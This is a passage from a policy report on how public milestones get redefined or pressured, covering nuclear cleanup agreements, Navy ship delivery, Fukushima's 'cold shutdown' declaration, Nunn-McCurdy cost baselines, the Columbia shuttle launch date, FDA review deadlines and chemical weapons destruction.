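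There are also good reasons to renegotiate. Federal cleanup law allows the parties to change an agreement in response to new information or changing conditions, and crews often don't know what is underground until they dig. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, builders of a plant to remove mercury from water found some of the bedrock deeper than estimated and had to redesign parts of the project. Money is another reason, because a site can't do work that Congress hasn't funded. Los Alamos therefore sets its enforceable milestones one year at a time, according to what the department can afford.

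Holding to an old date can do harm. In 2015 an independent review led by Vanderbilt University found that the office sometimes had to spend scarce money on outdated milestones and less serious risks because of the agreements. GAO had recommended in 1995 and 2002 that the department renegotiate milestones to reflect national priorities. More recently, GAO urged the office to pause work on a plant for Hanford's most radioactive waste until it had considered alternatives that might save tens of billions of dollars. The department refused, saying in part that a pause would conflict with existing milestones.

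So a changed date isn't evidence of gaming by itself. But these defences only justify setting a new date, not losing the record of the old one. An overseer who has both dates and the reason for the change can distinguish delays caused by deep bedrock from those caused by poor management. This is often necessary because the two problems occur together. The Oak Ridge plant was also late partly because of safety concerns and accidents under its first construction contractor.

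### What the department changed

GAO's 2019 report recommended that the office adopt a standard definition of a milestone, with rules for updating the records, and track original dates as well as changes. It also recommended that the office report to Congress every year, as the law already required, and give the original and revised dates for each milestone. Finally, it recommended that the office analyse the root causes of missed or postponed milestones. The office had not done this because it believed the department's requirement for such analysis covered only contract schedules.

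The department agreed with three of these recommendations and partly agreed with the one for a yearly report, for which it wanted more money and a clearer purpose. Although it agreed with the recommendation to track dates and considered it already closed, it also said that tracking original and changed dates would not help it manage the programme better.

The department did change its procedures, however, issuing rules in August 2021 that define milestones, require monthly updates and make sites include original dates in their reports. It also studied dozens of delayed, missed or cancelled milestones at two sites. It then decided that doing the same elsewhere would be "time consuming and potentially infeasible" and told officials to review trends in root causes each year instead. GAO closed three of its four recommendations as implemented. The fourth, for a yearly report to Congress with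 both dates, was still open in June 2025, and Congress had yet to receive the full report it was supposed to use for oversight.

The office still had problems with its historical records in 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), published in March, compared cost and schedule estimates from headquarters and the sites for 13 of the most expensive continuing activities. The two sets differed on the original estimates for four activities and on current cost estimates for six, and headquarters officials could not always explain why. The officials were also moving to a new database and relied on a contractor to retrieve old cost figures, which they could not always verify. These were internal estimates, not milestones agreed with regulators, so the findings don't show that the 2021 rules failed. But losing a baseline causes the same problem in both kinds of record. As of June 2026, GAO's recommendation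 on this data was still open, and the department planned to finish loading its records of past changes by the end of the fiscal year in September.

### Redefining completion in cleanup contracts

Since December 2019, the cleanup office has also tried to pay contractors for reaching "end states", meaning stated outcomes with defined completion criteria. This is a reasonable response to milestones that record only activity. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (July 2026) examined nine finished orders under these contracts. Three had no defined end state, and two of the other six achieved theirs as planned.

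The largest was a $1.8 billion order at Hanford with 26 end states. GAO found evidence that the contractor had completed 22, but the office had changed the scope for 12 of those. The contractor did not achieve one of the remaining four, and the records did not make clear what had happened to the other three. An official could truthfully report that the contractor had completed 85 per cent of the end states, although it had demonstrably completed only 10 of the 26, or 38 per cent, without a change of scope.

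At Oak Ridge, officials closed an order with 12 end states after moving all of its cleanup work to a new order, which had no planned completion date as of April 2026. Some changes are trivial, though. Idaho dropped the sealing of eight wells from a $96 million order, but this was only $30,000 of work, and dropping it left the wells available for testing.

A completion criterion can also stay the same while missing it has little effect on payment. One Savannah River order required the contractor to process 4.5 million gallons of liquid waste. The contractor processed about 4.2 million and earned $67 million, or 99 per cent of the target fee. Officials said they had deliberately put more of the fee on the early stages, where the technical risk was greatest. That may have been a fair way to share risk, but it gives the contractor little reason to finish the last part of the job, which is similar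 to the threshold effects in hospital targets.

### When is a warship delivered?

The Navy has come to use the word "delivery" for ships in very different conditions. A new warship first goes through acceptance trials, in which the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey looks for defects. Delivery comes next, when the Navy takes custody of the ship from the shipbuilder. A Navy supervisor signs a form that lists the outstanding defects and unfinished work for which the builder is responsible. The ship then goes through more trials, repairs and construction before the acquisition office hands it over to the fleet.

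Some work after delivery is unavoidable, since the Navy can't learn everything about a ship until a crew has used it at sea. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017) measured how much work remained on six ships, worth $6.3 billion together, that had been through the whole process. At delivery they had 363 significant construction deficiencies and 139 systems that did not meet a minimal functional standard. By the time the Navy handed the ships to the fleet, when the acquisition office was supposed to be finished, it had fixed all but 45 of the deficiencies, but 54 of the systems, more than a third, were still inadequate. Six ships are too few to represent the whole Navy, and GAO did not choose them at random.

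GAO expected a higher risk with USS Gerald R. Ford, the first of a new class of aircraft carriers, because the Navy planned to do much more work after delivery. When the Navy accepted the ship on 31 May 2017, none of the 11 elevators that carry weapons from its magazines towards the flight deck was ready for use. The Navy did not finish the last one until December 2021, more than four years later. In the meantime, the carrier could sail and launch aircraft but could not arm them as designed.

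Managers had incentives to accept ships in this state. Congress had capped Ford's cost to impose discipline. *Government Watchdog Finds Defective Ships Will Enter Navy*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaigning group in Washington, highlights GAO's finding that such caps may also encourage managers to accept ships with more deficiencies to stay under the limit. GAO had warned in 2014 that postponing construction work on Ford until after delivery could obscure the ship's total cost. Navy policy called for ships to be "mission-capable" at delivery but did not define the term, and each programme office chose its own standard of completeness.

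Congress had already tried to define delivery. Under a law of 23 December 2016, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Determination of vessel delivery dates*, a vessel is delivered on the date when the Secretary of the Navy determines that it is "assembled and complete" and when the Navy takes custody of it and all its systems. The Navy must use that date in its budget and acquisition reports. The U.S. Code also bars the Navy from listing the vessel as a battle force ship before then, so an unfinished ship cannot count toward the official size of the fleet.

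The law applied to ships that the Navy had already accepted or was still building. According to the U.S. Code, the Navy had until 1 January 2017, nine days after enactment, to certify that it had adjusted the delivery dates of several named ships, including the destroyer USS Zumwalt, which it had accepted in May 2016. The Navy announced Zumwalt's final delivery in April 2020, after installing and activating the combat system. The new definition made the ship's official delivery date almost four years later.

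The law had no such effect on Ford. The carrier was still under construction in December 2016, so it appears to fall under the law's catch-all for other vessels, yet the Navy counted it as delivered five months later. "Assembled and complete" is a better test than a transfer of custody, but its weak point is probably that the Secretary of the Navy decides whether a ship meets it. The Secretary's department is responsible for the programme and benefits from an earlier date.

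The Navy has a serious argument against a tighter definition. GAO reported that, as of April 2025, Navy officials thought it impractical to define fully in policy what a complete ship is and when the Navy should have one. Submarines and carriers have little in common, and a first-of-class ship contains equipment that nobody has used before. GAO replied that the policy governs quality at delivery, so it must describe the quality required. The Navy's own inspection board had recently blamed the missing definition for defects that the fleet then had to fix.

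Even if no single definition would suit every ship, the Navy could give Congress the delivery date along with the list of unfinished work that a supervisor already signs. Inspections have improved somewhat. Every ship that had its final contract trial in fiscal 2022 also had a later special trial or retrial. Since December 2018, the Navy has also included in its reports to Congress the date it hands each ship to the fleet.

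### "Cold shutdown condition" at Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the cores of three reactors melted. On 17 April the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), published a two-step roadmap. Step 1 was to take about three months. Step 2 was to take another three to six months and bring the reactors to a "cold shutdown condition". Japan's government would find it harder than usual to judge whether this milestone had been met, because the usual criterion depended on equipment that no longer existed.

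Cold shutdown is an established engineering term. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines it as a reactor coolant system at atmospheric pressure and below 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93°C) after the reactor has cooled down. Operators normally reach it with the chain reaction stopped and an intact core under water in a sealed vessel. Because the water then surrounds the fuel, the water temperature is good evidence about the fuel.

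At Fukushima this was no longer true. Water that workers pumped into the reactors leaked out through damaged vessels into the basements, and a makeshift system treated it and pumped some of it back. In July 2011 the government and TEPCO published their own definition of a cold shutdown condition, which had three main parts:

1. The temperature at the bottom of each reactor pressure vessel was generally below 100°C.
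2. Releases of radioactive material from the containment were under control, and new releases added little to the public's exposure. The target was no more than 1 millisievert a year at the site boundary.
3. The circulating cooling system was reliable enough to maintain the first two conditions in the medium term.

The main difference from the ordinary meaning of cold shutdown was that a low vessel temperature was no longer good evidence that the fuel was cool. Two weeks before the declaration, TEPCO published an analysis estimating that most of the fuel in the first reactor had melted through its pressure vessel and fallen to the floor of the containment. The instruments were also unreliable. In February 2012, a thermometer on the second reactor gave rapidly rising readings that TEPCO attributed to a fault.

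On 16 December 2011, within the roadmap's deadline, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda declared that the reactors had reached a state of cold shutdown and that the accident itself was over. The government argued that the plant had passed each of its published tests. Temperatures at the bottom of the three vessels were well below 100°C, and TEPCO estimated that new releases would expose someone at the site boundary to at most 0.1 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the target. The cooling system had backups, and Noda argued that radiation at the boundary would therefore stay low even if something unexpected happened. He also acknowledged that decontamination, health checks and compensation remained. The declaration allowed the government to start redrawing the evacuation zones and planning a decommissioning that it expected to take up to 40 years.

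Much of this defence holds up. The government published its criteria five months before it applied them, which is more defensible than weakening a test just before a deadline. The tests for releases and backup cooling covered dangers that the textbook definition leaves out, and the reactors have stayed cool.

The trouble was that the government used a familiar term, "cold shutdown", for a new test. Someone who knew the term would have pictured intact reactors that were safely switched off, and Noda encouraged that reading by adding that the accident was over. In March 2013 his successor, Shinzo Abe, told parliament that his government would not describe the accident as settled. Later that year TEPCO admitted that contaminated groundwater was reaching the sea, and a storage tank leaked about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water. Neither event contradicted the three criteria, which did not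 cover stored water. With a plainer name, such as "stable cooling", the government would have claimed only what it had tested.

### Measuring from the original baseline

The Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress passed in the early 1980s, is a partial remedy for rebaselining in major weapons programmes. It tracks unit cost in two ways. One measure divides the whole cost of developing and buying a system by the number of units, and the other counts only procurement cost. Both exclude general inflation. If either measure grows too much, the Pentagon has to tell Congress.

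Until 2006 the law measured growth only from the current baseline, so a programme's measured growth returned to zero when it received a new, higher baseline. In January 2006 Congress added a second test against the original baseline, with higher thresholds to allow for the longer period. A breach is "significant" when growth reaches 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original, and "critical" when it reaches 25 per cent over the current baseline or 50 per cent over the original.

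Suppose a missile had an original baseline of $100 million per unit, the Pentagon later raised the baseline to $140 million, and the estimate is now $155 million.

| Measured from | Growth | Significant breach at | Critical breach at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current baseline, $140 million | 11% | $161 million | $175 million | No breach |
| Original baseline, $100 million | 55% | $130 million | $150 million | Critical breach |

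The estimate is $15 million, or 10.7 per cent, above the last baseline of $140 million, so the older version of the law would not have required a report. The same estimate is $55 million above the original baseline, which passes the highest threshold.

A single jump from $100 million to $140 million would have been a critical breach under the old law, so Congress would have heard about it. Smaller increases could have avoided any breach. If a programme's unit cost grew by 14 per cent four times, with a new baseline after each increase, it would rise from $100 million to $114 million, $130 million, $148 million and finally $169 million without ever reaching the 15 per cent threshold. Under the present law, the third increase would be a significant breach and the fourth a critical one.

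The consequences are also stronger than in the cleanup agreements or the pit law. Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme with a critical breach will end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do. The department must also analyse the root cause. The nuclear cleanup has no equivalent. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) found that sites must analyse the causes of overruns above certain thresholds, but that the office did not have to report those causes or its progress in fixing them.

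The Secretary usually certifies the programme to continue. After the Sentinel nuclear missile had a critical breach in January 2024, the Pentagon estimated its total cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 figure, and certified it that July. It also withdrew the programme's approval to enter engineering development and ordered a restructuring. So the law is better at forcing an explanation than at stopping a programme, but that is still very useful to an overseer who mainly lacks information.

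The original baseline can also be reset. When Congress added the new test, it treated the current baseline as the original for programmes already more than 50 per cent over their original one. The Pentagon may also revise an original baseline after a critical breach. These exceptions are easier to defend than the cleanup office's lost dates, because a reset after a breach comes only once Congress has heard about the overrun. Unit cost can also rise because a programme buys fewer units. The Zumwalt destroyers had a critical breach in 2010 largely because the Navy had cut the class from ten ships to three, which spread the development cost over fewer ships.

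The same double test would work for dates. In 2017 Hanford's treatment plant was on time against its current milestone but six years late against the one in the 2012 plan, and a yearly report with both dates would have shown this. Congress would also need the original completion criterion to see whether the definition of a finished plant had changed, just as judging an aircraft carrier's unit cost requires knowing whether it includes working elevators.

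## Does pressure to meet a public date make dangerous technology less safe?

The nuclear-cleanup office looked punctual because it kept moving its dates. In 2002, NASA instead held to a launch date of 19 February 2004 that its own managers expected to miss, and it trimmed inspections and tests to get closer to meeting it. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has a section on whether the 2004 launch date contributed to the accident.

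### Why NASA fixed on 19 February 2004

By 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule. NASA was on probation with the White House and Congress, as the Board put it, and had to prove that it could keep to a budget and a timetable. Its plan for regaining their trust centred on one shuttle flight, STS-120, which would carry a section of the station called Node 2. Installing Node 2 would bring the station to the configuration known as "U.S. Core Complete". If NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station.

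In 2001 a task force on the station's costs recommended saving money by flying no more than four shuttles a year to the station. Planners rearranged the assembly sequence to fit, which put the launch of Node 2 on 19 February 2004, a day with no special meaning. By all accounts the date was realistic at the time, and managers assumed that NASA would grant them a delay if they had good reason for one. Employees associated the date with Sean O'Keefe, the new head of NASA, who had proposed the station's management plan in his previous job at the White House budget office.

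Headquarters made sure everyone knew the date. The shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and charts of the spare days left before the Node 2 launch typically took up more than half of their slides. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver with a clock counting down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it funny because they thought the date was impossible, but they also took it as a sign of what headquarters cared about.

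### The shrinking margin

To launch Node 2 on time, NASA had to prepare and fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Four of those were due in the last five months, a rate of 9.6 a year. The commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster had criticised NASA for the pace of its flights in 1985, when it flew nine missions with four shuttles available and no station to assemble. In 2002, one of its four shuttles, Discovery, was starting 17 months of maintenance, and another, Columbia, had never been equipped to visit the station. The other two would have had to alternate on five missions in a row, so managers decided to convert Columbia for station work as soon as it returned from its next flight, STS-107.

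Station missions also had to fly in a fixed order, so a delay to one delayed those behind it. Technical problems grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002. In September managers moved four station flights to new dates but kept the Node 2 launch date, squeezing the same work into less time. According to the e-mail announcing the changes, the Node 2 launch "remains 2/19/04".

To recover time, managers planned for staff to work through the winter holidays and hired a third shift. At the Kennedy Space Center, they reduced the scope of some tests on station hardware and ran more tasks at once. One of the charts for O'Keefe lists a reduction in structural inspection requirements among the actions that had recovered time. Training suffered as well. Seven flight controllers worked on STS-107 without current certifications, and NASA had already assigned five of them to the next mission, which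 left them little time to recertify.

These measures were not enough. In December 2002 the managers showed O'Keefe a slide forecasting that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004. The last line of the slide was "Program Target Remains 2/19/04". NASA's internal reporting on the schedule was therefore fairly honest, and O'Keefe had the kind of warning that Congress never got about the nuclear cleanup. But he and his managers kept the target, and staff went on taking small risks to meet a date that they would probably miss.

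### How NASA classified the foam

The original specification for the shuttle required its external fuel tank to shed no debris that could endanger the vehicle. The tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. After the first, by Columbia in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Because every shuttle struck by foam from the tank came home safely, engineers and managers gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

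NASA did keep one safeguard. When it noticed that foam had come off the bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted piece near the front of the tank, it recorded an "In-Flight Anomaly". This at least required somebody to solve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the crew before the next launch, although the proofs were often weak.

On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, a chunk of bipod foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came loose and dented a ring on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photographic analysts recommended recording an In-Flight Anomaly. The shuttle programme's control board instead assigned the fuel-tank office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix, which did not have to be completed before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was the first known loss of bipod foam that NASA had not classified as an anomaly.

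The action was due on 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for 10 November. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107. So NASA had two deadlines, one for launching Node 2 and one for understanding the foam. The launch date, which had a screen saver counting down to it, could not move by a day, but the foam deadline slipped by months with little objection.

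At the review that cleared STS-113 to fly, the manager of the fuel-tank project presented a slide with the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed and the conclusion that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It had counted only the flights since the last loss NASA knew of, and had given equal weight to the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to fail. The Board later found losses on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent. Two of those losses had gone unnoticed and one was on Columbia's last flight, but the four NASA already knew about would have given a rate of about 6 per cent. Over ten flights, a 1 per cent chance per flight gives about a 10 per cent chance of losing bipod foam at least once, while a 10 per cent chance per flight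 gives about 65 per cent.

The reviewers debated whether to call foam "not a safety-of-flight issue" or an "accepted risk", chose "accepted risk", and let the shuttle fly. A delay beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past the agreed 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date.

### Concern for the date during Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing 81.9 seconds later, and analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. Engineers and one manager made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but senior managers decided not to ask for any.

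Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, also helped lead preparations for the next flight, STS-114. The Board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. On 21 January she reread the argument that had cleared STS-113 to fly and e-mailed Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the STS-113 review without objecting. The next day she told Dittemore that she had asked the manager of the fuel-tank project to address the foam at a meeting on moving the next shuttle out of its hangar. Managers also arranged for photographs of Columbia's wing to be rushed to Houston after landing, to help justify flying STS-114.

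Ham had seen that the argument for flying was bad. She treated this as a problem for the next launch, but it was also a reason to worry about the shuttle already in orbit.

### What workers and managers told the investigators

The Board became interested in the date because several NASA employees brought it up without being asked. Investigators then asked people throughout the shuttle and station programmes whether there had been undue pressure to meet it. Various senior managers said there had definitely been none. Workers in both programmes described a strong focus on Node 2, and some had begun to fear for safety. One said that 19 February "just seemed like an arbitrary date" and could not see why NASA was trying to meet it at all costs. Another doubted that people had enough time to work through technical problems properly. A third thought the date probably affected people's decisions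 subconsciously, even if they didn't want it to.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board sided with the workers, and the charts and the screen saver support them. The managers' denials may still have been sincere, because nobody needed to order an unsafe launch. Managers asked staff to find spare days and praised them for each one they found. The agency was proud of its can-do attitude and nobody wanted to be the person who said the date was impossible, so a manager at the top could honestly report that no one had complained.

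### Did the date cause the accident?

There is strong evidence that the date put pressure on staff, but weaker evidence that this pressure led to the loss of Columbia. The Board wrote in one passage that the environment created by headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia", but it formally found only that the countdown "may have begun to influence managers' decisions".

The date caused the deaths only if it changed a decision about foam and a different decision could have saved the crew. The best candidate is the decision to classify the STS-112 foam strike as an "action" rather than an anomaly. NASA broke with its usual practice when the schedule had no slack left, and calling the strike an anomaly might have delayed later flights. The timing suggests that the date influenced the decision, but no document shows a manager choosing the milder label to protect Node 2, and the station crew's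 180-day limit was a separate reason to launch on time.

NASA had also grown used to foam loss long before anyone planned the Node 2 launch. In 1992 it launched a mission before resolving the anomaly from the previous one, and the fuel-tank office was already describing lost foam as no threat to flight. Many managers seem to have believed this. On the second day of Columbia's flight, before any analysis had begun, they were telling colleagues that the strike was not a safety issue. Engineers then estimated the damage from a piece of about 1,200 cubic inches, using a model that earlier tests had validated only for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. People who believed foam was harmless might have made the same mistakes even with an extra year in the schedule.

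It is also uncertain whether a better decision after launch would have saved the crew. The Board described a rescue and repair that might have brought them home, but it would have been difficult and nobody had practised it. Stopping in October to fix the foam would have been safer, since Columbia would have stayed on the ground.

The date probably contributed. It gave managers a reason not to reopen a question they had been getting wrong for years, and it took away the time in which somebody might have done so. In terms of the multitask model, milestone work and safety work competed for the same engineers and the same weeks. The Board called deadlines an important management tool, but recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether the deadlines were adding risk.

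### Review deadlines for new drugs

Columbia is a single case that investigators studied because it ended in disaster, and no board examined hurried launches that went well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States, allows a better comparison because it has made hundreds of similar decisions under published deadlines.

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patients' groups and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted a "review clock" of six months for a priority drug, meaning one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard one. The limit for standard drugs fell to ten months after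 1997. The agency was supposed to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that the law did not require it to meet the deadline for any particular drug, but if it missed too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff.

The scheme sped up reviews, as its supporters wanted. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the paper in print the same year. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with data for a longer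 period.

They first estimated, for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, then became nearly 12 times less likely by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline changed from 12 months to ten. This pattern is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadlines, although the fall after the ten-month deadline was not statistically significant.

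Bunching of this kind can be harmless, as it may have been when English emergency departments found beds for patients in the last minutes before the four-hour target. Carpenter and colleagues therefore studied what happened to 337 drugs, approved between 1993 and 2007, after they went on sale. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. A black-box warning is the most serious warning on an American drug label.

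| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before the deadline | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from sale for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| One or more dosage forms discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges follow from the paper's standard errors. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be chance. If 2 per cent of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, a ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 per cent of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had roughly 70 per cent more safety alerts.

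The first range is wide because safety withdrawals are rare and the estimate rests on few events. The true ratio could be modest or enormous.

### How a deadline might weaken a drug review

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. The label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what can go wrong. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a last-minute rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs without them. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved in the final two months before the deadline seemed less likely than the rest to have had a committee review, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

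If this explanation is right, the deadline could do harm even when reviewers approved a reasonable drug, because they could approve it with too few warnings on its label. The FDA would then add the black-box warning after patients had been hurt.

### The dispute over the data

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result. They wrote that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, which are factors that could affect both when a drug was approved and how safe it was. After cleaning the data and adding such variables, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was also one of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 paper, so the criticism comes partly from the agency under examination, which is also the one that knows its records best.

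The objection is serious because there were so few withdrawals that changing the approval date or status of a handful of drugs could change an odds ratio substantially. But a loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that deadlines are harmless. A sample of a few hundred drugs could miss a real effect of moderate size, particularly after an analyst adds more variables to the model.

Even with perfect data, selection rather than deadline pressure could explain a link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Drugs were not assigned at random to early or late approval. An easy application may go through early, while a drug with a worrying side effect may keep reviewers arguing until the deadline. That drug would be more likely to cause trouble later however long the FDA had taken.

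Carpenter and colleagues tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline were simply riskier to begin with. They adjusted for the disease a drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the manufacturer's experience, and they matched drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved after the same length of review before 1992. If drugs that take that long to review are simply riskier, the older ones should have been riskier too. The researchers reported that this comparison supported their main result. For the main safety measures, they also found the pattern in both priority and standard reviews, even though the two have deadlines in different months.

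The simplest version of the selection argument has another difficulty. If harder cases take longer and are more dangerous, the drugs that ran past the deadline should be the most dangerous, yet they are in the safer comparison group. But those drugs may have needed another round of work, in which the company supplied more data or the FDA improved the label. In that case, the extra time would have made them safer, which is close to what the deadline's critics claim.

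None of this rules out unmeasured differences. For example, companies may push hardest for on-time approval of the drugs they expect to sell most widely, and a side effect is easier to detect in a million patients than in a thousand. Carpenter and colleagues concede that no adjustment can remove this kind of problem from observational data. In principle, the 1997 change allows a sharper test. If deadlines cause the harm, the extra risk for standard drugs should have moved from months 11 and 12 to months 9 and 10, as the peak in approvals did. There is no obvious reason why selection by difficulty would move it by exactly two months.

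There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals, but only suggestive and disputed evidence that they made those approvals less safe. Even if they did, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept, because patients also suffer while they wait for a drug that works.

### A visible date and a safety judgement that can bend

NASA and the FDA were both answering to politicians who had lost patience with delay, and anyone could see if a shuttle was still on the ground on 20 February or a review had entered its seventh month. A weak safety decision is much harder to see because it may never cause harm, and any harm may come years later and have several possible causes. Carpenter and colleagues argue that agencies in general face a quick, measurable penalty for lateness, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and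 slow to appear.

Staff at both agencies could also soften some safety judgements without breaking a rule. They could downgrade an anomaly to an action at NASA, and skip a committee meeting or cut short the discussion of a label at the FDA. None of these changes would have shown up as a missed date on a schedule. NASA managers counted the days of schedule margin every month but kept no similar running total of the risks they were accepting, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought they had lost track of the total.

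Better verification of the milestone would have helped little, because it would have been easy to confirm whether Node 2 had reached orbit, and drug approval dates are on record. An auditor who checked only those facts would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had lowered a safety requirement since the last report, and whether the person who approved the change was also responsible for meeting the date.

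Pressure to meet a public date can therefore make a dangerous technology less safe, and in NASA's case it probably did. But it doesn't always. The United States destroyed its chemical weapons under treaty deadlines at least as public as the Node 2 launch date, and it let those deadlines slip for the sake of safety.

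## When have public milestones worked?

A schedule "worked", in this section, if the programme reached the promised result and outsiders could see how late it was running. Three American programmes did this, though all of them missed deadlines: the destruction of chemical weapons, the repair of government computers before the year 2000, and NASA's purchase of cargo flights to the International Space Station. Safety was one reason the chemical weapons programme ran late, but so were years of poor management.

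### Destroying declared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy the chemical weapons they declared. It also set intermediate steps for Category 1, the highest-risk class of weapons.

| Share of Category 1 weapons destroyed | Original deadline | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | Met |
| 20% | April 2002 | Met |
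| 45% | April 2004 | Missed; sought an extension to December 2007 |
| 100% | April 2007 | Missed; extended to April 2012 and missed again; finished in July 2023 |

Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, missed even the first milestone for destroying them. Brugger (2000), in *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia*, reports that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded by merging that milestone with the second. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017.

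Destroyed weapons are unusually good to count because each tonne of nerve agent destroyed is part of the goal itself. The total was also hard to manipulate once the work had begun, because a government that fell behind could not improve its percentage by excluding some of its declared weapons. However, a government that declared too little at the start could reach 100 per cent and still have chemical weapons. According to GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation*, the State Department believed in 2004 that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not made full declarations.

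Verification was strong for the declared weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, kept its own inspectors at the plants while the weapons were being destroyed, so it did not rely only on governments' own reports.

The inspectors still needed a rule for when destruction was complete. The convention defines destruction as converting a chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons. Incineration meets this definition fairly clearly. Neutralisation, in which workers mix the agent with hot water or an alkaline solution, is harder to judge because it leaves a large volume of liquid waste that can still contain chemicals the treaty controls. Members disagreed about whether the agent counted as destroyed after this first stage or only after a second process had treated the waste. This mattered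 to Russia, which relied on two-stage plants and was short of time, because counting the first stage would let it claim each percentage milestone earlier.

### Why the American deadlines slipped

American law gave priority to safety before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. In 1985 Congress ordered the Pentagon to destroy its stockpile of older chemical weapons by September 1994, with "maximum protection" for the environment, the public and the workers. The convention likewise requires its members to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment. Neither text explicitly allows a government to miss the deadline if it can't meet it safely. But a manager who had to choose between a deadline and a safety rule knew that the law used stronger terms for safety.

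Colorado and Kentucky objected to incinerating chemical weapons, and in 1996 Congress held back money for incinerators at the two sites while the Army tested alternatives. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (2000) reported that the Army had destroyed about 17.7 per cent of the stockpile by January 2000 and could destroy about 90 per cent by the 2007 deadline. The last 10 per cent might miss the deadline because nobody had yet shown that the proposed alternative was safe and effective. GAO was right about where the trouble would be, although the other sites were late too. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) put the share destroyed at over 90 per cent and quoted a State Department commitment to finish the job in a way consistent with public safety and environmental protection.

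The delay may not have made anyone safer. Old munitions are dangerous to store, and GAO warned in a later review that further delay would probably prolong the public's exposure to the stockpile. It also described a "decade long trend of missed schedule milestones". In September 2001 the Pentagon had set later dates and raised its cost estimate from $15 billion to $24 billion. Managers also concentrated on the nearest target. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007) found that the responsible Army agency had an annual performance measure tied to the 45 per cent step, but none tied to destroying everything at each remaining site.

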